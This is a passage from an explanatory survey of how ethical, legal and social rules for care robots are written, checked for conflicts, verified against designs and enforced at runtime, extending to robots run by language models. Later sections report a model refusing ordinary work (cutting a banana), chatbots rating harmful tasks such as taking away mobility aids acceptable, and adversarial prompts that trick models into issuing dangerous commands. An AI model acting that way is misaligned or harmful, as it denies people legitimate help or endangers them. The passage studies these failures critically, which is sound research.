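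A response without a time limit also means different things in the two tools. SLEECVAL allows it to happen at any later time, but LEGOS-SLEEC requires it to happen immediately. The rule "When dressing starts, finish dressing" is therefore weak in SLEECVAL and impossible to follow in LEGOS-SLEEC, where the robot would have to finish at the instant it started. Teams that use both tools should give every response an explicit time limit.

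*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) recommends fixing conflicts first, then over-restriction and insufficiency, and redundancy last. If a conflict means that an event can never lawfully happen, every other rule triggered by that event looks redundant, so a team that deleted redundant rules first could delete ones it needs.

### What the checkers found

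The checkers have found many defects in rules written by experts:

| Study | Robot | Rules | Conflicts | Redundancies | Time for both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLEECVAL, 2023 | Dressing robot | 9 | 4 | 2 | Under 30 seconds |
| SLEECVAL, 2023 | Firefighting drone | 7 | 1 | 7 | Under 70 seconds |
| Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025 | Dressing robot | 21 | 3 | 6 | At most 38 minutes |
| Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025 | Firefighting drone | 17 | 8 | 22 | Not reported |

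In the 2025 study, five experts, mostly in law, ethics and psychology, wrote 27 of the 38 rules, and the researchers added the rest. The experts then reviewed all 39 defects the tool reported and agreed that every one was real. The researchers and experts also searched by hand for defects the tool had missed, and they report none.

This is encouraging, but many of the defects were easy to agree on. The drone had few capabilities, so several experts wrote similar rules for it. The conflicts in the dressing robot's rules arose because experts wrote the same rule using different names for the same capability. These results show that the tool is good at cleaning up a list of rules that several people wrote separately. They are weaker evidence that it finds clashes between values, such as the one between autonomy and safety in ALMI's rules.

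Longer deadlines slow the checks considerably because the measures can change at every one-second tock. When the researchers doubled every deadline for the dressing robot, the two checks took up to 92 minutes. They took over five hours with deadlines four times the original length. At eight times, the redundancy check on the full set did not finish within six hours, even on a server with two terabytes of memory. The prediction in the 2023 paper that checking 100 to 200 rules would take no more than tens of minutes on a laptop now looks optimistic. A longer tock would help when all the deadlines are multiples of it, but the tool did not yet support this.

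Feng, Townsend and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on a wider range of systems. Their nine cases included ALMI, the dressing robot, a forest drone, a hospital triage system and a system that monitors drivers' attention. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules. The team found 62 issues in them, about one for every four rules. All eight co-wrote the paper, though none belonged to the group that developed the method. People with no stake in the tool might find it harder to use.

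Non-specialists also need to understand the results. The eight people who tried SLEECVAL found the language intuitive but wanted clearer messages than FDR's traces. LEGOS-SLEEC instead highlights the parts of the rules that cause a defect. For the redundant 30-minute curtains rule, for example, it shows the two rules that make it redundant. According to *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a preliminary study with eight stakeholders helped the developers decide what to improve.

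### Help from language models

The checkers treat the names of capabilities as arbitrary labels. Suppose that when a robot's battery is low, one rule requires it to mute its notifications and another requires it to send the user a warning. The user won't get the warning if notifications are muted, but a checker that has no information about what muting does finds no conflict.

Feng, Marsso and colleagues used a language model to supply this missing knowledge. Given descriptions of the capabilities, GPT-4 suggested that muting notifications contradicts sending a warning. Their approach, RAINCOAT, also covers other relations, such as two names meaning the same thing or one event implying another. A program removes logically inconsistent suggestions, stakeholders review the rest, and the checker then uses the approved relations. This could also help when experts use different names for one capability.

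The stakeholders' review is important because a wrong relation can create a false conflict or hide a real one. A correct relation may matter only under certain deadlines. Muting and warning conflict here because both must happen at once. If the robot had five minutes for each, it could send the warning and then mute itself. The paper's example of a relation, "closing the door happens before locking it", does not match its printed definition, under which the relation would mean that someone must have locked the door before anyone closes it.

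Language models can also explain defects in the rules. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, which gives a language model the rules, a description of the robot and FDR's counterexample. The model describes the conflict in plain English and suggests two ways to resolve it.

Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology took part in a test of the tool. Each group had 25 minutes to repair a set of four rules with deliberate defects. Both groups used the tool first, one working on ALMI and the other on the forest drone. They then swapped robots and worked without the tool.

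| Task | Resolved | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, with the model | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| Forest drone, with the model | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
| ALMI, by hand | 2 of 4 | Ran out of time | 6 |
| Forest drone, by hand | 2 of 4 | Ran out of time | 8 |

Both groups did better with the model, even though practice should have helped them on the later task, which they did by hand. But each row describes a single group, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants liked the explanations but had some trouble with incorrect syntax in the suggestions, which is probably less of a problem with newer models.

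Kleijwegt and colleagues measured how quickly the conflicts disappeared, which doesn't show whether the repaired rules were good. The model's suggestions may include changing or removing a rule, and the quickest repair can be to delete a norm that someone cares about. Choosing which of two rules should give way is a moral decision as well as a technical one, and people in a hurry may accept the model's suggestion without discussion.

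### Conditions that hold by degree

The curtains rule treats the user being undressed or highly distressed as yes-or-no conditions, but both come in degrees. The SLEEC language allows a scale, so a rule can refer to distress above "medium", but somebody still has to decide where medium ends. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, use fuzzy logic to handle such conditions, as Dyoub and Lisi did for patients who refuse medicine. Assadi and Inverardi also replace "unless" with a chain of if-then-else, which they consider less ambiguous.

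To define "dressed", the user gives each type of garment a score between 0 and 1 and sets a threshold for the total. In the example, tops score 0.4, trousers and skirts score 0.5, and the threshold is 0.8. A user in a shirt and trousers scores 0.9 and counts as dressed. A user in one sock and a hat, with scores of 0.12 and 0.11, counts as undressed. Choosing these values lets people apply their own standards or those of their culture. But the printed algorithm adds each distinct score only once. If a user gave tops and trousers 0.5 each, the robot would count only one of them and treat someone wearing both as undressed.

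The robot estimates distress from the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each can belong partly to two neighbouring categories, such as medium and high. Three categories for each of the four inputs give 81 combinations, and a rule assigns each one a distress level of 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 0.8 (high). The robot averages these levels, giving more weight to combinations that fit the readings better. In the example, the average is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user.

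Assadi and Inverardi interpret 0.635 as mainly high distress. But if only medium and high results contribute, their formula gives this score when medium has 55% of the weight and high has 45%:

0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635

The robot would therefore treat someone as highly distressed when the readings fit medium distress better. The heart-rate categories have the opposite problem. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate starts to count as high only above 153 beats per minute and counts fully only above 180. Rates this high are typical of hard exercise, and a frightened person sitting on a bed might never reach them.

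Fuzzy logic makes these judgements explicit, so a team can examine and adjust them. The robot still has a cut-off, keeping the curtains closed at 0.60 and opening them at 0.61. Fuzzy logic also cannot make heart rate and blood pressure a good measure of distress.

### Consistent rules that are still bad

A team can resolve any conflict between rules by deleting one of them. If ALMI's designers deleted the exception for users who do not assent, the robot would call support after every fall, and the rules about falls and smoke alarms would no longer conflict. The conflict would also disappear if the robot never called support after a fall. A solver cannot choose between these fixes, because the choice depends on how much the user's refusal should count.

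A rule can also be harmful on its own. One rule requires the dressing robot to dress an underdressed user within two minutes, or within 90 seconds if the room is below 19°C and 60 seconds if it is below 17°C. The deadlines are meant to keep the user warm, and they don't contradict each other. But hurrying could hurt or frighten someone with stiff joints, which may well be stiffer in the cold. LEGOS-SLEEC would report a problem only if someone had listed slow, gentle dressing in a cold room as a desired behaviour.

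The checks in this section can also miss unfair rules. A sample rule for DAISY, the hospital triage system, prohibits it from examining patients of a particular religion unless they request it or there is a medical emergency. The rule's writers probably wanted to respect religious objections. But the system infers an objection from the patient's religion instead of asking, and a patient who does not know about the rule may not realise they need to request an examination. Someone familiar with that religion would probably notice this problem quickly, but unless they had a chance to object, the rule would pass every check.

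## Checking that the robot obeys the rules, before and during use

After agreeing on a set of rules, a team must check whether its robot follows them. It can compare the rules with a model of the robot's controller before deployment and add software that applies the rules while the robot is working.

### Comparing a design with a rule

Getir Yaman and colleagues check designs drawn in RoboChart. Their software translates the design and each rule into tock-CSP, and FDR compares them.

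Ordinary refinement requires the rule to allow everything the design can do, which is too strict for this check. The process for the curtains rule contains only the user's request, the robot's possible responses, and readings of the user's dress and distress. A robot that also fetched a glass of water would fail because the rule contains no such event, and so would a robot that took the two readings in a different order. Calinescu and colleagues explain that standard notions of conformance cannot distinguish the capabilities a robot needs for its mission from those it uses to perceive its surroundings. For example, a rule that applies above a certain temperature doesn't require the robot to carry a thermometer if it can get the temperature some other way.

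Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore ignore whatever the rule does not mention. Let E be the set of events in the rule. A design conforms if, for every trace t₁ of the design, the rule allows a trace t₂ such that

t₁ ↾ E = t₂ ↾ E

where ↾ E means "with every event outside E removed". At each remaining event, the measures used in the rule must also have the same values in both traces. The robot may do other things and take extra readings in any order, but it must respond correctly, and on time, to the values it has.

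For example, one rule forbids a simple firefighting drone to fly home within five minutes of sounding its alarm. In FDR's counterexample, the drone reads a light wind and a temperature of 36°C, starts its camera, detects a person and finds that its battery is low. It sounds the alarm and flies home one second later, when the battery becomes critical. Removing the events that the rule does not mention leaves only the alarm and the flight home, which break the rule because they are only one second apart.

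### A fall while the robot is fetching ingredients

The design for ALMI that finishes its current task before responding to an emergency breaks the rule about falls. In the full counterexample, each tock stands for one minute:

| Minutes after the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the fall | The robot tells the user, who is not busy, that it is mealtime. A minute later it starts fetching ingredients. |
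| 0 | The robot detects the user on the floor. |
| 3 | The robot stops fetching ingredients. |
| 5 | The robot establishes that the user assents and calls support. |

The rule allows four minutes, so the fifth tock breaks it. If the steps after fetching always take two minutes, the robot has to stop fetching within two minutes of the fall. Calinescu and colleagues describe the robot's usual response as immediate, so a team that tested only an idle robot would miss the fault.

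The trace also shows a timing problem. The rule depends on whether the user assents when they fall, but this robot does not find out until five minutes later. By then, someone who would have accepted help at once may be unconscious, and under the original rule the robot would treat their silence as a lack of assent.

### Results for two robots

Getir Yaman and colleagues checked designs for the drone and the dressing robot after experts had removed the conflicts and redundancies from their rules:

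| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules remaining after repairs | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design obeyed | 1 | 4 |
| Checking time | 14 seconds | 863 seconds, for four of the rules |

Only seven of the 25 rules in the two rule sets were checked, and the designs obeyed five of them. A rule can be checked only if the design includes every event the rule mentions, but the researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine capabilities that future versions might have. This was a good way to test the rule language, but it left most of the rules untested against a robot.

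The drone failed the rule for when its battery is critically low. Under this rule, it should fly home unless a person is nearby and the temperature is above a set limit, in which case it should sound its alarm. The design sent the drone home without checking again for people, so the engineers had to change it. The drone passed the rule against flying home after an alarm, but only because the team had since limited that rule to times when the battery is charged.

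The dressing robot's failure is harder to interpret. The design broke the rule about abandoned dressing, which gives the robot two minutes to agree on another attempt before it must call support. In the counterexample, the user falls and agrees to a call, and dressing is then abandoned. The design requires the robot to complete the call within one minute, but the rule's translation blocks the call for two minutes. An expert accepted that the one-minute deadline was too strict, and the proposed fix was to relax it.

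This seems to be the wrong repair. Few people would read the rule about abandoned dressing as forbidding a call for someone who has fallen. The published rule about falls also requires a call within one minute if the user assents and there is no emergency, so a slower design would break that rule instead. The team could add an exception to the dressing rule for a user who has fallen.

A passed check also needs careful interpretation. In the article's description, the robot responds to a fall by deciding whether to call support and then opening the curtains, with no mention of checking whether the user is dressed. The design still passed the curtains rule, which applies only when the user asks for the curtains to be open. To catch this omission, the checks would need a separate rule against exposing an undressed user.

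SLEEC-TK, the toolkit of Getir Yaman and colleagues, shows engineers a table of which rules passed and which failed. The method is still in use. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) teaches it using the example of the dressing robot.

### Enforcing the rules during use

Many robots learn or adapt after deployment, so their makers cannot verify all their behaviour in advance. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, designed software that wraps around a robot and applies SLEEC rules as it works. Their scenario is a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet at a rehabilitation centre. The software works in four steps:

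1. A monitor takes readings from the robot's own perception system and converts them into the conditions used in the rules. For example, it converts a temperature of 26°C or more into "the room is too warm".
2. When a condition changes, the enforcer runs an executable version of the rules, which returns a list of obligations.
3. An executor converts the obligations into tasks that the robot can perform.
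4. The robot's behaviour manager, which schedules its tasks, carries these out in place of what it had planned.

The enforcer therefore works mainly by replacing actions. A rule can also delay an action, such as showing the next exercise only after a minute's rest, or provide an alternative if a deadline is missed. Some obligations are prohibitions, such as not sharing medical data without the patient's consent. Unlike the ethical governor for weapons, which did inspect every action the robot proposed, the enforcer would not stop a harmful action that no rule covers.

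Calinescu and colleagues describe "guardrails" for ALMI that would also block actions. Their example shows how easily a correction to a rule can be lost when the rule is implemented in software. The revised rule about falls forbids a call only if the user responds and does not assent. The guardrail, as they describe it, prevents a call unless the user assents or something more urgent happens, such as a smoke alarm going off. A programmer who followed this description would bring back the original problem, which is that an unconscious user cannot assent to a call.

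### What the enforcement tests measured

To test the enforcer, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out which obligations the nine rules imposed in each. A small wheeled robot supplied simulated readings, while a workstation ran the enforcement software. The enforcer produced the correct obligations in all 750 cases. The robot received its instructions an average of 76 milliseconds after conditions changed, and at most 104 milliseconds after. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of that time.

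Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses. In a further 5,500 tests on artificial rule sets, a set of 40 rules with two clauses each took only about 15 milliseconds to evaluate, so speed is unlikely to be a problem for a home robot.

These times cover only the period until the robot receives its instructions. The robot must then reach a stable point where it can safely change tasks. If ALMI still took three minutes to stop fetching ingredients and two more to make the call, it would miss the four-minute deadline even if the enforcer decided in a tenth of a second.

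The 750 correct results show that the software applies the rules as the researchers interpret them. They do not show that the rules lead to good care. One rule covers a patient who has stopped exercising. By default, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. The exceptions concern patients who did too few repetitions, who have already been encouraged, and who have a physical problem caused by the exercises. The enforcer follows Troquard and colleagues' reading of exceptions, in which a later one counts only if all the earlier ones apply:

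| Patient with a physical problem | Obligation |
|---|---|
| Completed all the repetitions | Show the next exercise after a minute |
| Did too few and has not been encouraged | Encourage the patient |
| Did too few and has been encouraged | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not interrupt a session when a patient merely lacked motivation. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary software. But if a patient strained a knee on the last repetition, the robot would show them another exercise, and this would pass a test that bases the right answer on the same interpretation.

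When a rule has several exceptions, the York checker follows the last one that applies. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the York rules for the drone as its example. The drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it goes home, unless the temperature is above 35°C. If it is 40°C and nobody is nearby, the York checker finds that the rule requires nothing, but the paper's enforcer makes the drone sound its alarm. A team that used both tools could therefore verify a design against one interpretation of the rule and enforce another.

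### Building the exceptions into the robot's tasks

*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules inside the robot's tasks instead of in a separate enforcer. In context-oriented programming, a command has several versions, and the program selects one according to the circumstances. The curtains rule, for example, becomes three versions of one command: open the curtains, refuse and explain why, or warn the user and then open them.

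One component monitors the circumstances and another activates the right version, so the program is ready when the request comes. The design works with ROS, a widely used framework for robot software. A reader can see which piece of code belongs to which exception, but a programmer has to write every version. Casadei and colleagues report no measurements of speed or accuracy. They also describe the exceptions inconsistently. In their text, the last exception whose condition holds takes effect, but in their formula all the earlier conditions must hold too.

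### When users or norms change

Checking a design and enforcing rules during use give different kinds of assurance:

| | Checking a design | Enforcement during use |
|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | Every behaviour of the model obeys the rules checked | The robot receives the obligations that the rules require in its current situation |
| What it costs | A RoboChart model, plus seconds or minutes of computing for each rule | Software that connects the rules to the robot's sensors and tasks, plus about a tenth of a second per decision |
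| If a norm changes | Engineers repeat the check and may have to redesign the robot | The team uploads new rules, and changes the code only if they need a new condition or task |
| If the user changes | The design adapts only in ways its rules and measures allow for | The team can load different rules for the new user |

The York language can allow for different users in a limited way. A rule can contain a constant, such as a deadline, whose value someone sets when the robot is installed. If a new user needs longer to answer questions, a carer could extend the deadline, but the engineers would have to check the design again because a longer wait might break another rule.

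An enforcer can accept new rules while the robot is running, which risks introducing rules that conflict with each other. De Sanctis and colleagues propose repeating the formal analysis whenever rules are revised, but a care home in a hurry might skip this because uploading a rule is much quicker than checking it for conflicts.

It is less clear whether the rules should follow each user's wishes. The paper on the process states that SLEEC rules reflect socially recognised values, not individual preferences. In the paper on the enforcer, the same researchers suggest adapting rules to individual users' values, and perhaps letting users negotiate an obligation with the robot. A shared rule can also include preferences as conditions. For example, one of the nine rules requires the robot to encourage a tired patient unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence. Such a rule is easier to check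 than a separate rule set for each person, but it covers only preferences that someone anticipated.

Other researchers want robots to adapt their plans as well as their responses. Calinescu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Partis and others on adapting an autonomous agent's workflow (its sequence of tasks) to norms. They present it as a step from fixed rule sets towards robots that update their behaviour when they detect that people's expectations have changed. For ALMI, that could mean rearranging the cooking steps around a new user's prayers instead of interrupting them with a reminder. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson and Salas-Damian, 2025) similarly uses changing norms to guide an AI system's planning among people.

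Calinescu and colleagues regard how to preserve the guarantees made during development as an open problem when a robot adapts in this way. A proof about the old workflow does not automatically cover the new one, so the robot would have to check each new plan before following it. Adding an enforcer raises the same difficulty, because it can override the robot's tasks. A proof about the original controller then no longer describes the whole system unless the model includes the enforcer.

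### When the robot misreads the user

Both methods can apply a rule correctly to a false reading. For example, suppose home robots detect 500 falls and misread whether the user agrees to a call in 2% of them. The robots then base 10 decisions on a wrong reading, even if their design fully conforms to the rule.

If the robot mistakes a refusal for assent, it calls support against the user's wishes. The opposite mistake may mean that someone who asked for help never gets it, because the revised rule forbids the robot to call for one minute and doesn't require it to call afterwards.

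A conformance check cannot reveal any of the ten errors, because it compares the rule and the design using the same recorded value, and neither includes what the user actually said. De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcer cannot correct the errors either, because it gets its conditions from the robot's own perception system. In the 750 tests, the researchers supplied the conditions directly so that the robot's perception would not affect the results.

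A robot could ask again whenever it detects a refusal. If it had an independent 2% chance of misreading each answer, the chance of it misreading assent as refusal twice would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a television that drowned out the first answer will probably drown out the second.

Engineers can measure perception errors and include them in the model. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes how to do this for systems that use neural networks for perception. For each kind of environment, engineers use recorded sensor data to estimate how likely the perception system is to produce each output in each true state. They combine these probabilities with models of the controller and the machine's movement to build a Markov chain, in which every step has a probability, and use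 it to calculate the chance of reaching an error state. For ALMI, an error state could be one in which a user who wanted help had not received a call within four minutes.

Separating the environments matters because an average can hide the worst one. The 10 errors in the invented example might be distributed like this:

| Room | Falls | Misread answers | Wrongly based decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
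| Quiet | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| Television on | 100 | 6% | 6 |

If the television were on during 400 of the falls instead of 100, the same robots would make 25 such decisions (24 with the television on and 1 with it off). A team that knew only the 2% average could not have predicted this.

Another approach is to search for the errors that do the most damage. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) describes a program that looks for cases in which a perception failure makes a system unsafe. The program uses these cases to build a simple model of the errors, then builds a controller that can withstand them, and repeats the process until the controller keeps the system safe. The paper demonstrates this in simulations of lane keeping and automatic braking.

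Care robots are harder to test this way, because engineers can count errors only if they know the true state. They can measure the distance to the car in front, but people may disagree about whether "I suppose so" counts as assent. A team would need several people, preferably including the speakers, to label recorded answers, and would have to decide what the robot should do when the labels differ.

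Getir Yaman and colleagues plan to let stakeholders write rules that vary the robot's response with how certain it is. A robot that was only 60% sure that someone had refused could then ask again or call a relative. This would help only if the robot's estimates were reliable, because a robot that was 99% sure but wrong would still act on its mistake.

### Testing the model's events and clock

Each event in a model stands for a longer process in the real robot. In the dressing robot's design, "support called" marks the end of an operation that includes connecting the phone and dialling. This takes at most a minute in the model, so engineers need to time it on the actual equipment, including when the network is poor. They must also decide whether the event means that the phone rang or that somebody answered, because if ringing is enough, the robot can obey the rule even when nobody answers.

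The model's clock can also understate delays. Suppose one tock stands for a minute. If a fall happens just after a tock and a call happens just before the fifth tock after the fall, there are only four tocks between them, although almost five minutes have passed. In general, k tocks between two events can mean any real delay between k − 1 and k + 1 units. To guarantee a four-minute limit with this clock, engineers should allow only three tocks, or use a shorter unit.

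A shorter unit makes consent harder to model, since a week contains 604,800 one-second tocks. One solution is to treat current consent as a measure in the model of a fall, and to check the weekly renewal in a separate model that counts days. Tests on the robot should then cover cases that involve both models, such as consent that expires between a fall and the call. An enforcer could handle long periods more easily, because it follows only the sequence of events that occurs instead of every possible one. But the prototype on the humanoid robot did not yet implement time limits, so it could not enforce even the one-minute rest between exercises.

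Calinescu and colleagues suggest testing with digital twins, which are detailed simulations of a particular robot and its surroundings. They note that researchers still need to connect these simulations formally to SLEEC rules. A simulation could make the user fall at every stage of cooking, which nobody could test safely with a frail person. The results would depend on how realistically the simulated user behaved.

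### Trials with people

The studies of checking and enforcement have so far involved experts much more than users. Six people with backgrounds in philosophy, law, ethics and robotics used SLEEC-TK on nine case studies and gave generally positive feedback. The ALMI team consulted users and carers at the Alzheimer's centre and made a video in which the robot helps with cooking and responds to a simulated fall.

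De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics about their rules. All four worked in computing-related fields and had published on SLEEC. The interviews improved the rules. For example, the robot now asks permission to keep the door open if the room is too warm and the patient values privacy. The researchers also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot. But their evaluation did not include patients or nurses, who might have questioned showing another exercise to someone in pain.

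A trial with users could record what they wanted, what the robot detected and what it did, so that researchers could tell a misreading from a bad rule. It would also need to run long enough for people to tire of the robot's questions or change their minds about calls. Falls would still be hard to study, because volunteers who pretend to fall know they are safe and will probably answer "Are you okay?" more clearly than an injured person would. Staged trials are therefore likely to underestimate how often the robot misreads an answer.

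## Specifying behaviour for robots run by language models

Model checking needs a finite description of the controller, such as the states and arrows of a RoboChart diagram, but a robot run by language models has no such description. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a system that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. One model handles conversation, monitors the room and plans tasks lasting several minutes. It passes each step to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into motor movements. Both models learned their behaviour from data, so engineers have no diagram to translate into CSP.

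The instructions are open-ended too. ALMI's designers knew that it would cook and respond to emergencies, but the owner of a general-purpose robot might ask it to iron a shirt, read out a letter or hold the baby. Nobody can write a rule for every request in advance. The language model's training data partly makes up for this because it contains many descriptions of how people behave. A robot may therefore close the curtains before undressing someone even if nobody gave it that rule. It can also pick up prejudices from the same data.

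Engineers can still apply formal rules at one point in the system, when the planning model calls a tool. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers list the robot's abilities, such as navigation, as tools for this model. Each call is a separate event, so software can check "open the curtains" against a rule before the robot moves. The arm movements within a call such as "put on the shirt" are continuous, so software has to measure them as they happen.

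### Norms that nobody wrote down

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, investigated which norms two language models had absorbed. They used a method called SayCan, in which the robot has a fixed list of actions and the model calculates how likely the text of each action, l, is to follow a description of the situation, i. The robot picks the action with the highest p(l | i). The full method also considers whether the robot can carry out each action, but Azeem and colleagues assumed that it could carry them all out equally well.

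One description, for example, gave the robot the options of standing close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away, and ended just before the choice. Azeem and colleagues varied the person's gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. They did the same for other tasks, such as choosing a facial expression or asking someone for help.

GPT-3.5 predicted that autistic people, and nobody else, would prefer the robot to stay far away. Mistral 7B, a small open model, predicted this for atheists and Jewish people. It also chose disgust as the robot's expression on seeing someone Jewish, Muslim, Christian or Iraqi. When GPT-3.5 had to choose which of two people the robot should ask to cook dinner, it nearly always chose the person without a disability, whatever the other person's disability was.

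Small changes in wording altered GPT-3.5's answers. It predicted a dirty room when the occupant was described as "Gypsy" but not when the occupant was described as "Romani". In a hotel lobby, its answers favoured white guests over "African American" guests, but "Black" guests over white ones. ALMI's team could fix a bad rule by editing it, but these patterns don't come from a line of text that anyone can edit.

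Both models are obsolete, and the method forced them to choose even when the person's identity was irrelevant, so the results don't show how a current robot would behave. Designers can leave descriptions of a person's identity out of the prompt, although a robot with a camera will still see a wheelchair or a headscarf. The test is still useful because a team can repeat it with the model its robot uses.

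### Harmful instructions

Azeem and colleagues also gave four chatbots from December 2023 a list of tasks for a robot, 31 of them harmful. The chatbots rated how difficult each task was and, in a second version of the prompt, whether it was acceptable. Four of the harmful tasks, such as telling criminals from other people at the entrance to a building, were impossible to do properly.

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Impossible tasks rated feasible (both prompts, maximum 8) |
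|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |

Azeem and colleagues consider a model unsafe for a general-purpose robot if it fails even once, and add that a perfect score would not prove a robot safe. The acceptability ratings are the most informative, because a model that rates theft as feasible may still refuse to steal.

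All four chatbots accepted one harmful task, taking away people's mobility aids without their permission. Someone who has never depended on a wheelchair may see moving one into a corner as tidying up. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected "sexual predation" but accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Wrong ratings fell from about a fifth of the total to about an eighth when the prompt also asked about acceptability. Azeem and colleagues ran each prompt only once per chatbot, so small differences between chatbots mean little.

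Their list of impossible tasks includes sorting people by emotion, because scientists dispute whether anyone can reliably read emotions from faces. The dressing robot has to make a very similar judgement to apply its exception for a highly distressed user.

### Rules in the prompt

A developer can write norms down and put them at the start of every prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a text a constitution. They use it to check instructions:

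1. A vision-language model receives the constitution, a camera image, a description of the robot's role and a proposed instruction.
2. The prompt asks whether the instruction violates the constitution.
3. The model answers yes or no, gives a reason, cites the relevant rule and suggests a correction.

In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model reports a violation, cites a rule about fire hazards and suggests turning the stove off first.

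A carer or user can read and edit a constitution, unlike a formula in LTL. A constitution can also include matters that formal specifications rarely cover. One of the constitutions requires the robot to speak politely, respect people's privacy and property, and obtain consent before any action. But these requirements are closer to principles than to SLEEC rules. Taken literally, the consent rule would stop the robot from calling for help for an unconscious user, as ALMI's first rule about falls did. Another rule in the same constitution requires the robot to seek help without hesitation when a situation becomes unsafe. No "unless" clause connects the two rules, so the model has to determine which should take priority.

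In a live trial over a video link, a language model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule in its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, under a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues regard the banana refusal as a failure of common sense, but think the egg case raises a moral question on which people disagree.

### Rules generated from examples of harm

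Most of the rules in these constitutions came from a largely automatic process:

1. The process starts with a photograph of an ordinary home or office.
2. A language model suggests a hazard to add, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator adds it.
3. The model invents good and bad instructions for the new scene and writes rules that would prevent the bad ones.
4. A merging step adds each rule to the constitution only if it says something new and creates no ethical conflict.
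5. An amending step invents a case in which a rule gives the wrong result and revises the rule to cover it. This step can run many times.

The last step automates what Townsend and colleagues' stakeholders do when they add defeaters. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. The exceptions multiply here as well. Ten rounds of amendment expanded one set of 128 rules from 12,520 to 297,982 characters, about the length of a 50,000-word book. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before a robot uses it, but few families would finish reading one that long.

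They tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark whose validation set has 2,273 instructions in 310 situations. The situations come from the edited photographs, reports of injuries treated in American hospitals, and invented or fictional dilemmas. People had labelled 1,140 of the instructions as desirable or undesirable, and the score is the share of answers that match people's judgements. In a second, adversarial test, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

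| Constitution | Length in characters | Ordinary test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules from images | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
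| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. Most of the improvement comes from the adversarial test, in which a model without a constitution has no rules to follow. On the ordinary test, the longest constitution raised the score by only about four points. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, so some of the top scorer's lead is probably luck. The much shorter "Good Person" text scored slightly higher on the ordinary test, and amending the Three Laws lowered their scores on both tests.

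In a further trial, a second model acted as a guard and reviewed seven dangerous driving commands, such as hitting a pedestrian, that attackers had tricked another model into issuing. The guard rejected all seven with the best constitutions, and also with no constitution if the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and warned it about tricks. Because every command was dangerous, a guard that rejected everything would also have scored 100%. The trial therefore could not detect needless refusals, which do happen, as the banana example shows.

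### Training on judged examples

Besides putting rules in a prompt, developers can change the model itself by training it on examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) did this for physical limits, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*. They generated examples with written reasoning about the robot's limits, trained models to reproduce that reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The resulting models did better on these tasks than any general model they tested.

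They also replaced the first benchmark with ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

- *Injury*: 319 written scenarios based on hospital reports, with questions about the likely injury and the effect of a proposed action.
- *Video*: 287 generated clips in which a safe situation becomes dangerous.
- *Constraints*: 164 images, each with a physical limit. The model has to point to objects that the robot can handle.

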